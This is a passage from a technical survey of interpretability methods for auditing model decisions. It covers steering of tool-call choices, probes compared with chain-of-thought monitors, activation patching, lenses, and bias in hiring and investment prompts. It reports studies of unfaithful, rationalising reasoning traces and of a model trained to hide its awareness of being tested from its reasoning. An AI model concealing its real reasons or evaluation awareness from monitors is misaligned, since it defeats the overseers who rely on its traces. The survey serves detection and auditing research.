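GLM needed larger steering strengths on BFCL because its activations there were much larger. As a control, Esakkiraja and colleagues steered with a direction for "true" against "false" from an unrelated logic task, and this flipped no decisions. The result is surprising because random vectors flipped many answers in the experiments of Cox and colleagues. A single unrelated direction is also a weaker control than many random ones. In addition, Esakkiraja and colleagues describe adding the control direction during generation, whereas they also applied the tool direction while the model read the prompt.

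These flips show that the direction affects the decision, but not that the model had decided before it began to reason, since the vector acted throughout the trace. Qwen3-4B was harder to steer with its reasoning switched off. At strength 12 on When2Call, the flip rates fell from 49% to 18% one way and from 62% to 29% the other. The trace seems to have amplified the vector's effect, perhaps by adding hundreds of tokens for it to act on. Applying the vector only at the last prompt token, then letting the model reason without it, would better test whether the model decides before reasoning.

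Steering may also have worked mainly on close cases. For both models, both benchmarks and both steering directions, the cases that flipped had longer traces before steering than those that didn't, and longer traces probably indicate harder decisions. When Qwen3-4B was steered towards calling a tool on When2Call, for instance, the cases that flipped had originally averaged 420 reasoning tokens, and those that didn't had averaged 158.

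The traces contained rationalisations here too. When Qwen3-4B was asked to "play baby Shark" with only a volume control available, it normally responded that it couldn't play songs. Under steering, it wrote in its trace that the user must want the volume function, and it set the volume to 100.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the original traces with those steered at the highest strengths. Across both steered models and both benchmarks, they agreed on how to classify 161 traces that had flipped towards a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model invented a fact, a setting or a user's wish, and in 48 it noted an obstacle and then dismissed it. In the 88 classified flips away from a tool call, the model invented support in only 4, hesitated at length or wavered in 61, and argued fluently for the new decision in 23. The amount of invention therefore depends on the decision as well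 as on the model, because doubt is enough to justify not calling a tool, whereas calling an unsuitable one needs a pretext.

Esakkiraja and colleagues put the probability that two judges agree by chance at 1/36, but that is the probability that both choose one particular category. With six equally likely categories, chance agreement is 6 × 1/36, or 1/6. The judges agreed on 62 to 93% of cases, which is still well above chance.

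### Why GPT-OSS 20B resisted steering

Cox and colleagues could hardly steer OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS 20B. Probes were considerably weaker on it than on the instruction-tuned models for every task except anachronisms, where the AUC exceeded 0.9 but steering still failed. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models determine their answers mostly during the trace. For tool calls, however, early probes were strong on reasoning models, and steering often changed the models' decisions.

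The task explains at least part of the difference in probe strength, because GPT-OSS 20B appears in both studies. In an appendix, Esakkiraja and colleagues report that early probes predict its tool calls well at both medium and high reasoning effort. The same model's decisions can therefore be much easier to predict on one task than on another, although the two teams fitted their probes differently.

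Tool calls may be especially predictable because the prompt nearly determines them. For example, some When2Call prompts contain no tools. The BFCL test combines a dataset in which the tools don't match the request with one in which a tool easily solves it, so a probe that only distinguished the two datasets could predict most decisions. Comparing the probe with a classifier trained on the words of the prompt would show how much the activations add, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report such a classifier.

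The resistance to steering is harder to explain. It can't be a property of reasoning models in general, since Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B are also reasoning models. Unlike them, GPT-OSS 20B is a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiments because they thought it would need another technique. The kind of decision may matter too. A model can check an anachronism by writing down two dates, which might undo the effect of early steering, whereas an ambiguous request gives it less to check. The tool direction also acted on the prompt as well as the trace, unlike the vectors of Cox and colleagues.

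The existing results cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the model, task and method all changed together. To tell them apart, one would have to steer GPT-OSS 20B on tool calls and Qwen3-4B on anachronisms, using the same method for both.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues tested the same two models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B, on an easier and a harder set of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that take several steps to answer.

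On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering both predicted the final answer well from the start of the trace, and the monitor matched them only later. In one history question, the probe assigned over 90% confidence to option B before the reasoning began. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of all three methods started near chance and rose together.

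The *performativity rate* summarises this as the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy, where position in the trace runs from 0 to 1. On MMLU-Redux, the rate was 0.417 for R1 and 0.435 for GPT-OSS 120B. On the hard GPQA-Diamond questions, it was 0.012 for R1 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS, so GPT-OSS's written reasoning tracked its answers less closely than R1's did.

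The rate measures how quickly the monitor catches up with the probe. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 100% and the monitor's from 30% to 100%. The slopes are 0.2 and 0.7, so the rate is 0.5, the same as the initial gap. If the probe rises from 60% to 100% and the monitor from 10% to 50%, both slopes are 0.4 and the rate is 0, even though the monitor stays 50 points behind. Missing a constant gap rarely matters for exam questions, because the trace normally ends by naming the answer. If a model's traces never include the relevant information, an auditor should look at the gap itself.

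Difficulty also depends on the model. In smaller models distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its output), the answers to MMLU-Redux became predictable later in the trace. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved mainly in the second half. A finding about early verdicts in one model may therefore not hold for a smaller or larger model on the same task.

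Boppana and colleagues also tested whether signs of hesitation in the text, such as backtracking, match uncertainty in the activations. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. The monitor detected 0.020 such signs per reasoning step in these traces and 0.045 in the others. Written hesitation is therefore some evidence of internal uncertainty, but it does not reliably show when the decision inside the model changes. In R1, reconsiderations on MMLU-Redux were twice as common soon after a shift in the probe's prediction, but this did not hold on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, hesitation tended to come before the shift. The results also depended on how "soon" was defined.

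To see how much the rest of the trace contributes, the researchers stopped the model's reasoning once the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's prediction as the answer. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, this cut token use by 68% and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Most of the omitted text was therefore unnecessary for getting these questions right.

### Verdicts that change late

Hiring, lending and legal decisions often lack a single correct answer that a model could recall. JeaniceK, Robbins and Taraz, in a five-day project for an AI safety training programme, studied a legal example. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote 92 criminal cases with ambiguous evidence, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B reasoned about each before answering "guilty" or "innocent". After every sentence of the trace, the researchers forced an early verdict and recorded

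L = logit("innocent") − logit("guilty")

A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token, so a positive L means the model leans towards "innocent".

L moved back and forth as the model considered the evidence, and in some cases changed sign near the end. In a drug case, L moved sharply towards "guilty" after a sentence about the quantity of cocaine and the paraphernalia, then returned to neutral after the defendant's explanation that the scale was for dieting. These shifts follow the text closely, as one would expect if the written reasoning contributes to the verdict. An auditor who read only the first forced verdict would have misjudged such cases.

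Forced verdicts also have a weakness, because obtaining one means interrupting the model and prompting it for an answer, which doesn't normally happen. Boppana and colleagues found that, among the distilled R1 models, forced answering did worse relative to the probe in smaller models, and they suggest that the unnatural prompt is the reason. The legal study used a model of similar size, so some of the change in L may be noise.

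JeaniceK and colleagues also trained probes to predict L without interrupting the trace. An attention probe predicted the sign of L correctly for up to 95% of sentences in new cases. In the main comparison of probe types, a linear probe on averaged activations scored 72%, and two other designs scored between 24% and 33%. The researchers suspect that the worst designs predicted the same verdict every time. If so, always predicting the opposite verdict would have scored between 67% and 76%, about as well as the linear probe. Probes trained on the legal cases also transferred poorly to other kinds of judgement. Because the probes were trained to predict the forced verdict, a good score shows only that a probe can predict what the model would answer if interrupted.

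### Probes against monitors

A fairer comparison gives the probe and the monitor the same question and scores both against behavioural labels. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) did this in *Catching rationalization in the act*, using a version of the hint test. They repeated each question with a hint towards each option in turn. The hint was an expert's opinion, an answer already attributed to the model, or an answer in the metadata. If the model chose the hinted option only when it received the hint, they labelled its reasoning *motivated*, and if it would have chosen that option anyway, *aligned*.

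These labels record whether the cue changed the answer, so a probe trained on them could be called an *influence probe*, as distinct from a verdict probe or a criterion probe. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained such probes on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B and compared them with a GPT-5-nano monitor that had the full prompt, trace and answer. Probes applied before the trace distinguished motivated from aligned reasoning about as well as the monitor. Probes applied at the end of the trace did better, though only slightly for Llama. Most of the results come from a non-linear probe, and linear probes usually did worse, especially before the trace.

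Mirtaheri and Belkin conclude that activations are a more reliable source than the trace, but their set-up favoured the probes. The probes learned from thousands of labelled examples, while the monitor was a small model with instructions and no examples. For the expert and metadata hints, the researchers also removed every trace that contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata", and those traces would be the easiest for a monitor to classify. The comparison therefore measures what a probe adds when the trace does not reveal the cue, but not which method would catch more cases overall.

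A detector could also predict the labels fairly often without detecting any effect of the hint. With four options, the model's answer is aligned only when the hint names the option the model would choose anyway, and that option is often correct. A detector with access to the correct answers could therefore label every wrong hinted answer motivated and every correct one aligned, and it would often be right. Comparing the probes with a baseline that uses only the correctness of the hint would show how much the probes add.

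A second experiment tested whether a probe could recover which option the hint named. For Qwen with an expert hint, the probe's accuracy in a middle layer was 0.99 at the start of the trace, close to chance in the middle and 0.95 near the end. Mirtaheri and Belkin suggest that the model returns to the hint as it prepares its answer. The probe read single tokens, so, as with the dip in the tool-call study, the low accuracy may mean only that tokens in the middle of the trace don't carry this information.

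### A benchmark on which no method dominates

Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks to compare methods for analysing traces. They tested linear, attention and sparse-autoencoder probes, a classifier based on word counts, and four versions of a GPT-5.2 monitor, with and without examples. They trained or tuned every method on one kind of material, then tested it on similar material and on a different domain. They scored the methods by g-mean², where guessing gives 0.25.

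Two of the tasks involve detecting whether a cue influenced the answer. The first uses anecdotes from people who ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers ran the model on each anecdote 50 times without the user's opinion and 50 times with it. They labelled a trace that agreed with the user as influenced if the opinion raised the rate of agreement for that anecdote by more than 30 percentage points, and as uninfluenced if it raised the rate by less than 5. The repeated runs make these labels more reliable than Mirtaheri and Belkin's, which rest on single comparisons.

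On new anecdotes, the linear probe scored 0.809 and the best monitor 0.825. When the task changed to judging whether a comment was sarcastic, both fell to about chance, and the word-count classifier held up best. The AUCs fell less, so part of the drop came from thresholds that didn't suit the new domain.

The second task attributes an answer to a Stanford professor, and that answer is always correct. Correctness therefore can't be used to separate influenced answers from independent ones, as it could with Mirtaheri and Belkin's labels. On familiar kinds of question, the monitors scored 0.77 and the probes scored 0.60 to 0.66. On questions about everyday physics, the attention probe scored highest, at 0.67, and the monitor without examples fell to 0.46.

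The probes and the word-count classifier beat the monitors on six of the nine tasks, but no single method was consistently best. Some of the monitors' failures were simple biases. When asked whether a model was about to stop reasoning, the monitors that had to answer yes or no answered yes at least 97% of the time, although yes was correct in only half of the cases. An auditor can't assume that either type of method will do better on a new criterion, and good results in one domain are weak evidence about another.

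Ivanova and colleagues also found a confound that affects any influence probe. They forced an answer after each sentence of the trace and measured its *entropy*:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each possible answer. A model that gives two answers 50% each has an entropy of 1 bit, and one that gives them 95% and 5% has an entropy of 0.29 bits. Traces influenced by the user's opinion had higher entropy, and entropy alone distinguished them from the others with an AUC of 0.83. A probe could therefore do well by detecting close cases, which are the ones that a small push can change. The same applies to ordinary criteria. A probe trained to detect when religion changed a loan decision might detect only that the application was borderline. To rule this out, one should compare influenced and uninfluenced cases with similar entropy.

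### An early verdict does not identify its criterion

If a verdict probe predicts "reject" early in the trace, that doesn't show whether the debt ratio or the applicant's religion led to the rejection. A trace that later cites the debt ratio may still be accurate, since the model may have used that reason before writing it down. A verdict that emerges slowly may also depend on a criterion that the trace leaves out.

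The probe direction itself reveals little about which features led to the judgement. When Cox and colleagues converted their probe directions into the words that these directions make more likely, the words for anachronisms included "impossible". The probes seem to detect a general judgement about the case, which many different features could produce.

Combining the verdict probe with counterfactual pairs gets closer to the criterion. Let s be the probe's score at the last prompt token. The average effect of the criterion on the early verdict is then

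D = average of [s(with the criterion) − s(without it)]

If D is clearly different from zero, and larger than the shift from a matched paraphrase, the criterion changes the model's leaning before any reasoning. If D is near zero but the final verdicts differ, the criterion may take effect during the trace, or the probe may have missed its effect. None of these studies measured D for a criterion such as religion, though Mirtaheri and Belkin's paired hints come close.

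JeaniceK and colleagues tested which facts matter during the trace by replacing single sentences and letting the model continue from there. In 18 ambiguous cases, with 100 continuations each, the sentences that most affected a Llama 70B model's verdict were generally those that recalled facts of the case. Such facts are good candidates for counterfactual tests. In a separate experiment on the smaller model, they deleted facts from the indictment while keeping the original trace. This mainly affected the sentences that repeated those facts, probably because the trace still contained the information. An auditor who wants to remove a fact's influence from an existing trace also has to delete later mentions of it in the trace.

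### What a comparison supports

| Result | What one can say | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The verdict probe is right before the trace, and the monitor only later | The activations predicted the verdict before the text revealed it | Whether replacing the trace changes the verdict |
| The probe and the monitor improve together | The written steps may contribute to the verdict | Counterfactual pairs, since a criterion can act through the text without appearing in it |
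| The early probe predicts one verdict and the trace ends in another | The model changed course, or the probe was wrong | Forced verdicts along the trace |
| The probe and the monitor both fail until the end | The model may have decided late, or both methods may have missed an early verdict | An attention probe or a non-linear one |
| An influence probe flags a criterion that the trace doesn't cite | The trace may conceal the criterion, or the case may simply be close | Counterfactual pairs, and cases with similar entropy |
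| The trace cites a criterion, but an influence probe finds no effect | The citation may not reflect the cause, or the probe may have missed it | Counterfactual pairs |
| The trace cites a criterion, and an influence probe flags it | The criterion is a strong candidate | Counterfactual pairs, to measure the size and direction of its effect |

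## Locating the components that carry a criterion

A criterion probe can show that a model's activations encode an applicant's religion at some layer and token. To change the influence of religion, an engineer also needs to know the *mechanism*, the chain of components that carries this information from the sentence that mentions religion to the word "reject". If religion affects the verdict through two components in the middle layers, an edit there could remove its effect. An edit near the last layer might come too late, because the model may already have combined religion with the debt ratio into a general leaning towards "reject".

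Most work of this kind looks at *attention heads*, the parallel units that make up an attention block. Zhang and colleagues divide a head's work into two parts. One set of weights determines how much the current token i draws on each earlier token j, and another determines what the head copies from there:

head output at i = Σ aᵢⱼ (xⱼ W)

Here aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that token i gives to token j, xⱼ is the activation at token j, and W is a matrix of fixed weights. Religion can therefore act through a head by changing the activations the head copies (xⱼ) or how much attention the head gives to each part of the application (aᵢⱼ).

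Heads and layers are convenient units because an engineer can switch them off, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that networks don't divide naturally into heads and layers. A head often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept can spread over several layers. Editing a head that carries the religion criterion may therefore change other criteria too.

### Activation patching

*Activation patching* copies an activation from one run of a model into another, to test whether it carries the difference between them. Take two loan applications that differ only in religion, and let

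L = logit("approve") − logit("reject")

Suppose L is 2.0 for version A, which the model approves, and −1.0 for version B, which it rejects. The experiment has three steps:

1. Run version A and store its activations.
2. Run version B and record L.
3. Run version B again, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the stored one from version A. Let the later layers continue as usual and record L.

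If the third run gives L = 1.1, the patch has restored

(1.1 − (−1.0)) / (2.0 − (−1.0)) = 2.1 / 3.0 = 70%

of the difference. The patched run also ends in approval, but that is a much weaker result, because restoring just over a third of the difference would have been enough to push L above zero.

Repeating this for every layer and token produces a map of where the difference is. Patching restores nearly all of the difference at the tokens that name the religion in the earliest layers, where it amounts to swapping the input, and at the final token in the last layers, where it copies the finished verdict. Neither result is informative. The components to look for are in between, where the difference moves from the religion tokens to the final token.

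The two versions should have the same number of tokens, since otherwise a patch can put an activation in the wrong place. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that the restored share is unstable when the two versions have similar values of L, and can go far above 1 or below 0. If L is 0.5 for one version and 0.4 for the other, a patch that adds 0.3 to the lower value gives a restored share of 3. Such pairs will be common for a weak criterion, so it is safer to average the shift in L and the difference in L across many pairs, then divide the first average by the second.

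Copying an activation from A into B tests whether it is sufficient to restore the effect. Replacing it in A with the activation from B tests whether it is necessary. An activation can be sufficient but not necessary if another component carries the same information.

### Path patching and backup components

Patching a head changes the input to everything after it, so activation patching doesn't show which route the change takes to the verdict. *Path patching* tests one route at a time. Suppose a head in layer 10 (the sender) writes to the religion tokens, and a head in layer 18 (the receiver) writes to the final token. First, we run version B with the sender's output from version A, hold all other heads at their version-B values, and record the receiver's input. Then we run version B again, replace only the receiver's input with that recording, and let the later layers recompute.

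If patching the sender raises L by 2.1 and patching this one path raises it by 1.5, most of the sender's effect goes through the receiver. The receiver is then a good place to edit, particularly if the sender also supplies information the model needs for other purposes.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching to study how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model continues with "Mary", and a few attention heads copy that name to the end. When the researchers switched those heads off, the model did almost as well as before, because other heads that had contributed little, known as *backup heads*, took over the copying. This makes it harder to locate important components by switching them off.

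Backup heads can hide an important component. Suppose a head contributes 1.5 to L, and switching it off raises a backup's contribution from 0.1 to 1.3. L then falls by only 0.3, and an auditor may dismiss the head as unimportant. Even if an engineer edits that head, the criterion will still affect the verdict through the backup. A large gap between a head's contribution to L and the fall in L when it is switched off suggests that other heads are compensating. The auditor can then switch off the suspected group together, or hold the later heads at their original values during the test.

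Replacing a head's output with zero may put the model in a state that never occurs normally, so the verdict may change only because the model is damaged. Replacing it with the head's output from the other half of the counterfactual pair removes little besides the difference in religion. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also recommends comparing the result with that of replacing the same number of randomly chosen components.

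### Sparse autoencoders

Patching needs a criterion that somebody has already proposed. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Tiwari and colleagues used on deceptive answers, can help to find others, because it learns its features without labels. In symbols, its version of an activation is

h ≈ b + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …

where b is a constant vector and each a is the strength of a feature f. Training penalises both the approximation error and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers then name a feature by reading the texts on which it is strongest. An auditor could compare approved and rejected applicants with similar finances and look for features that differ. If one of them responded to church attendance, the next step would be to write counterfactual pairs for it.

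*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes several faults that would affect such a search. In *feature absorption*, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. The review's example is a feature for words beginning with S that fails on "short" because a separate feature for "short" responds instead. Similarly, a religion feature might stay at zero for an applicant who attends a mosque, and the auditor would underestimate how often religion comes up. A linear probe for religion would reveal the gap. In *feature splitting*, a larger autoencoder divides one feature into many. If religion were split into a dozen rare features, perhaps none of them would differ noticeably between approved and rejected applicants.

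The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random seed. Retraining it on the same data with a different seed often reproduces fewer than half of them. Frequent and clear features are more stable than rare ones, so a feature for a criterion that appears in few applications is less likely to recur. The review suggests probes or other supervised methods when the concept is already known.

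### Attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* links features across a model's layers for a single prompt, and each link measures how much a feature contributed to a later feature or to the next token. One way to build the graph is with a *cross-layer transcoder*, which replaces the model's feed-forward blocks with sparse features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and all later ones. An auditor who traces the links back from the output "reject" might find one feature for debt and another for religion.

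A graph of this kind can look more exact than it is. The method keeps the original run's attention patterns and normalisation values, and adds a correction at each layer for whatever the features miss. This guarantees an exact match with the original activations whatever the features are, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. When researchers replaced the activations of an 18-layer model entirely with the transcoder's reconstructions, the modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on only about 50% of prompts.

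Keeping the attention patterns fixed is a particular problem for decision criteria. If an applicant's religion makes an attention head draw more on the debt figures, the graph will include the debt figures but not why they received more weight. The computing time needed to train these transcoders is another obstacle. *Understanding AI from the Inside* puts it at about 3,844 hours for Gemma-2-9B on an H100, a high-end graphics processor.

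### Tracing positional bias in investment choices

In *Tracing Positional Bias in Financial Decision-Making*, Dimino, Saxena and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that make a model's choice between two companies depend on which one the prompt names first, a criterion few users would defend. They asked three Qwen2.5 models to choose the better investment from pairs of 18 large American technology and media companies. They presented every pair in both orders, with ten kinds of question, two prompt templates and four styles of adviser, and ran each combination three times, for a total of 73,440 observations.

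The effect is the probability of choosing a company when it comes first minus the probability when it comes second. The table gives typical effects in percentage points for six of the ten kinds of question, with the first template and the default style:

| Question about | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 62.1 | 31.9 | 28.1 |
| Financial health | 81.4 | 82.7 | 7.9 |
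| Environmental and social record | 76.5 | 49.3 | −2.0 |
| Market sentiment | 82.7 | 35.2 | −2.1 |
| Growth | 74.6 | 36.5 | 0.0 |
| Dividends | 68.1 | 59.0 | 0.0 |

These effects are far larger than those of religion or gender in the loan audit. In the two smaller models, the order often mattered more than the companies. The largest model was nearly free of the bias on most questions, but clearly showed it on risk.

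Dimino and colleagues also report a standardised effect size, r, which can mislead because it measures how consistent an effect is rather than how large. It comes from a rank-based test and reaches its maximum, about 0.87, when every difference has the same sign. On growth questions, the largest model has an r of 0.53 although the typical effect is 0.0 points.

The claim that a conservative adviser style amplifies the bias holds for r in most categories. In percentage points, however, the style reduced the effect on risk questions from 28.1 to 0.0 and shifted the effect on growth questions from 0.0 to −48.8, a strong preference for the company named second. An audit that used only the default style would have missed that preference.

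To find the components, they first converted the activations at each layer into scores for the two company names. The scores showed little preference in the early layers. The preference grew sharply after about layer 20 in the smaller models and around layers 35 to 40 in the largest. They then set each attention head to zero in turn and measured the change in the logit difference between the companies. This identified "universal" heads that recurred across question types and templates, with five in each of the smaller models and 13 in the largest. These heads were mostly in the middle and later layers. All 13 heads in the largest model were in layers 25 to 36, which fits with the preference becoming visible soon afterwards.

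The ranking kept the top 10% of heads for each template, and between 39.5% and 45.7% of these heads were the same for both. Chance would produce an overlap of about 10% at most, so the result is unlikely to be an accident.

It is less certain that these heads carry position. If a head favours Nvidia over Tesla regardless of their order, zeroing it would also change the logit difference. Averaging the signed changes over both orders would cancel such preferences, but the paper doesn't describe this step in its ranking of the heads. One of the heads in the 7-billion-parameter model is in the first layer, where zeroing may just disrupt how the model processes the prompt. The ranking may also have missed some heads because backup heads compensated when they were zeroed.

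Dimino and colleagues leave activation patching for future work. The method would suit this problem well, because two prompts that list the same two companies in opposite orders form a natural counterfactual pair. Until someone runs that test, the listed heads are candidates for an edit and not an established mechanism.

### Translating activations into words

The method that Dimino and colleagues used to read preferences layer by layer is the *logit lens*. It takes an activation from the middle of the model and applies the model's last step to it:

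word scores = U · norm(h)

U is the matrix that normally turns the last layer's activation into a score for each token, and norm is the model's final rescaling. The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in earlier layers as in the last one. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that the lens is unreliable in early layers and fails completely on some models.

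Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens* to avoid this assumption:

word scores = U · norm(Jh)

The matrix J describes how a small change in each number of h changes each number of the last layer's activation, at the same token and later ones. Researchers compute it once per layer by averaging over ordinary text. Suppose an early layer represents religion along (1, 0), later layers turn this into (0, 1), and U scores the word "religion" by the second number. If we ignore the rescaling, the logit lens gives the activation h = (2, 0) a score of 0 for "religion". The Jacobian lens gives it a score of 2 because it first converts h to Jh = (0, 2).

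The result is a list of words that the activation tends to make more likely. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding et al., 2026) shows that J is the best linear approximation to the later layers, and that its readouts are mainly predictions about the near future. Applying the lens to the sentence on religion may therefore reveal little about a verdict that comes hundreds of tokens later, so it is probably better to apply it to the final token of the prompt.

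According to *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), the lens has revealed intermediate concepts that models leave out of their answers to multi-step questions. One such concept would be "France" when a model is asked which currency is used where the Eiffel Tower stands. As with a probe, only an intervention can show that the model uses the concept. Researchers swap the lens coordinates of one concept for those of another and check whether the answer changes accordingly. For a loan model, one could swap "Muslim" for "Christian" in the activations without changing the text, which would amount to a counterfactual pair inside the model.

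The Jacobian lens's improvement over the logit lens varies. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a study of Minerva-7B, the Jacobian lens detected suppressed answers in slightly more cases than the logit lens at every depth, for example 14 against 12 in the first third of the layers and 25 against 21 in a later band. An intervention based on the Jacobian lens corrected 11 answers, while interventions using random directions or unrelated words corrected none.

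An *activation oracle* is a copy of the model trained to take activations as input and answer questions about them in sentences, such as "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) used about a million training examples, and training took only 10 hours of H100 time for an 8-billion-parameter model. The answers are easy to read but hard to verify. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can miss particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention religion, for example, is weak evidence that religion is absent.

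### VERITAS

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces VERITAS, a detector built on the Jacobian lens. Wang, He and colleagues took pairs of faithful and unfaithful traces for the same question and averaged the difference between their activations, separately for each layer and each fifth of the trace. They used the words whose lens directions best matched this difference as *anchors*. For a new trace, VERITAS measures how strongly the activations align with the anchors, where they align and how the alignment changes. A logistic regression then classifies the trace as faithful or unfaithful.

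VERITAS averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.749 over five datasets with activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with activations from Llama-3.1-8B. The best competing methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. One of the datasets, BonaFide, contains 1,016 traces whose answers followed a misleading hint, and traces that acknowledge the hint are labeled faithful. On BonaFide, VERITAS scored 0.852 with Qwen3-4B, while an ordinary probe that averaged its scores over the trace scored 0.758.

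That lead seems to come from the threshold, because the ordinary probe had a higher AUC than VERITAS, 0.898 against 0.883. Unfaithful traces made up 87.5% of BonaFide, and Wang and colleagues weighted the two classes equally when training VERITAS but not the probe. On the other four datasets, VERITAS also had the higher AUC with Qwen3.

The results are weak evidence about whether VERITAS could expose a criterion missing from a trace. BonaFide's labels depend on the trace's text, so a classifier can succeed by detecting the activations that go with acknowledging a hint. The language models used as text-only judges did poorly, but they had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Other models wrote most of the traces, and Qwen3 and Llama only processed the finished text. Their activations can't contain a reason that the original model never wrote down, except by inference from the question and trace.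 The anchors are general words such as "text", "provided" and "assess", so an auditor would learn that a trace looks unfaithful, but not that the decision was based on religion, for example.

### A test with a known omission

A better test needs a model that reacts to something it doesn't mention in its trace, and a record of when it reacts. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised that it was being tested, but not to mention this in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the activations that preceded it, using only detectors built on the original model, which had not learned what the sign meant.

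The best results came from just before the reasoning began. These are the median AUCs over four benchmarks:

| Method | Versions tried | Best median AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 10 | 0.661 |
| Jacobian lens | 22 | 0.717 |
| Activation oracle | 18 | 0.632 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because each comes from the best of many versions tested on the same data. The lens reached 0.821 on ordinary user conversations but only 0.516 on a set of prompts designed to trigger awareness of testing. On another benchmark, the opening word of the prompt alone predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, so a good score there does not necessarily reflect recognition of a test. Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable.

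An auditor searching for an unknown criterion has to consider the whole vocabulary, which is harder than what Donnelly and colleagues did, because they knew what the model was leaving out and could look for words about evaluation. The auditor's task is easier in that a loan application usually states the applicant's religion, while a model has to infer that it is being tested. But this means that words about religion may appear in the lens whether or not religion affects the verdict. A more useful search would compare applicants with similar finances but different verdicts, list the words whose lens scores differ most at the final prompt token, and write counterfactual pairs for those words. None of these studies tried this on hiring or lending decisions.

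## Removing a criterion from a decision

Suppose an employer uses a model to screen job applicants and doesn't want race or gender to affect who gets an interview. The employer could instruct the model to ignore them, delete them from the résumés, or edit the model's activations so that it can no longer tell the groups apart. Karvonen and Marks tested all three methods, of which only the last requires access to the model's weights.

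### Instructing the model

Karvonen and Marks used 111 real résumés for IT jobs and changed only the name and pronouns to signal race and gender. Each prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a short reminder that discrimination is illegal to a long explanation of fair hiring. The instructions seemed to work when the prompt was simple, with interview rates in four open models differing by at most about 2 percentage points between racial and gender groups.

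They then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and the job's location. Some prompts also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With the same anti-bias instructions, the differences in interview rates now reached 12 percentage points. In Mistral Small 24B, for example, the racial gap rose from 2 to 11 points. These figures are averages over the four instructions, and the gap reached 15 points with some individual instructions.

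The gaps consistently favoured Black over White applicants and women over men. Meta's culture text includes passages about diversity, which might have encouraged this, but the gaps stayed about the same when Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages.

The effects of prompt changes were hard to predict. With Meta's culture text in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only "yes" or "no". The gap disappeared when the models reasoned briefly first, but returned when the prompt also demanded the top 10% of candidates, so written reasoning did not reliably remove it.

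Reading the traces would not have corrected this mistake. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, and no trace mentioned either. In the example they print, the applicant has a long career in military IT. The trace for "Tamika Williams" describes the applicant's skills as transferable and recommends an interview. The trace for "Todd Baker" rejects the applicant for a dated résumé format and lack of experience at modern technology companies. Both traces mention these weaknesses, but only the second treats them as reasons to reject.

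Other work also suggests that instructions are unreliable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several prompt-based remedies and found none that worked consistently across models.

### Deleting the information

An employer can remove names and pronouns, but other details may still reveal an applicant's group. When Karvonen and Marks added college affiliations to anonymised résumés, for example, the models favoured applicants from historically Black colleges.

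In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 résumés without names and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of men or women from four ethnic groups in Singapore. From these details, 18 models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of at least 0.925 and gender with scores of at least 0.911. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity almost perfectly from the languages alone, but relied on activities and hobbies to identify gender.

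The models generally favored résumés with Chinese or Caucasian markers over those with Malay or Indian markers, and most often ranked Chinese men first. When they scored résumés one at a time, they ranked men above women in all four ethnic groups, the opposite of the gender effect that Karvonen and Marks found. An employer therefore can't use tests from another country to predict which group a model will favor.

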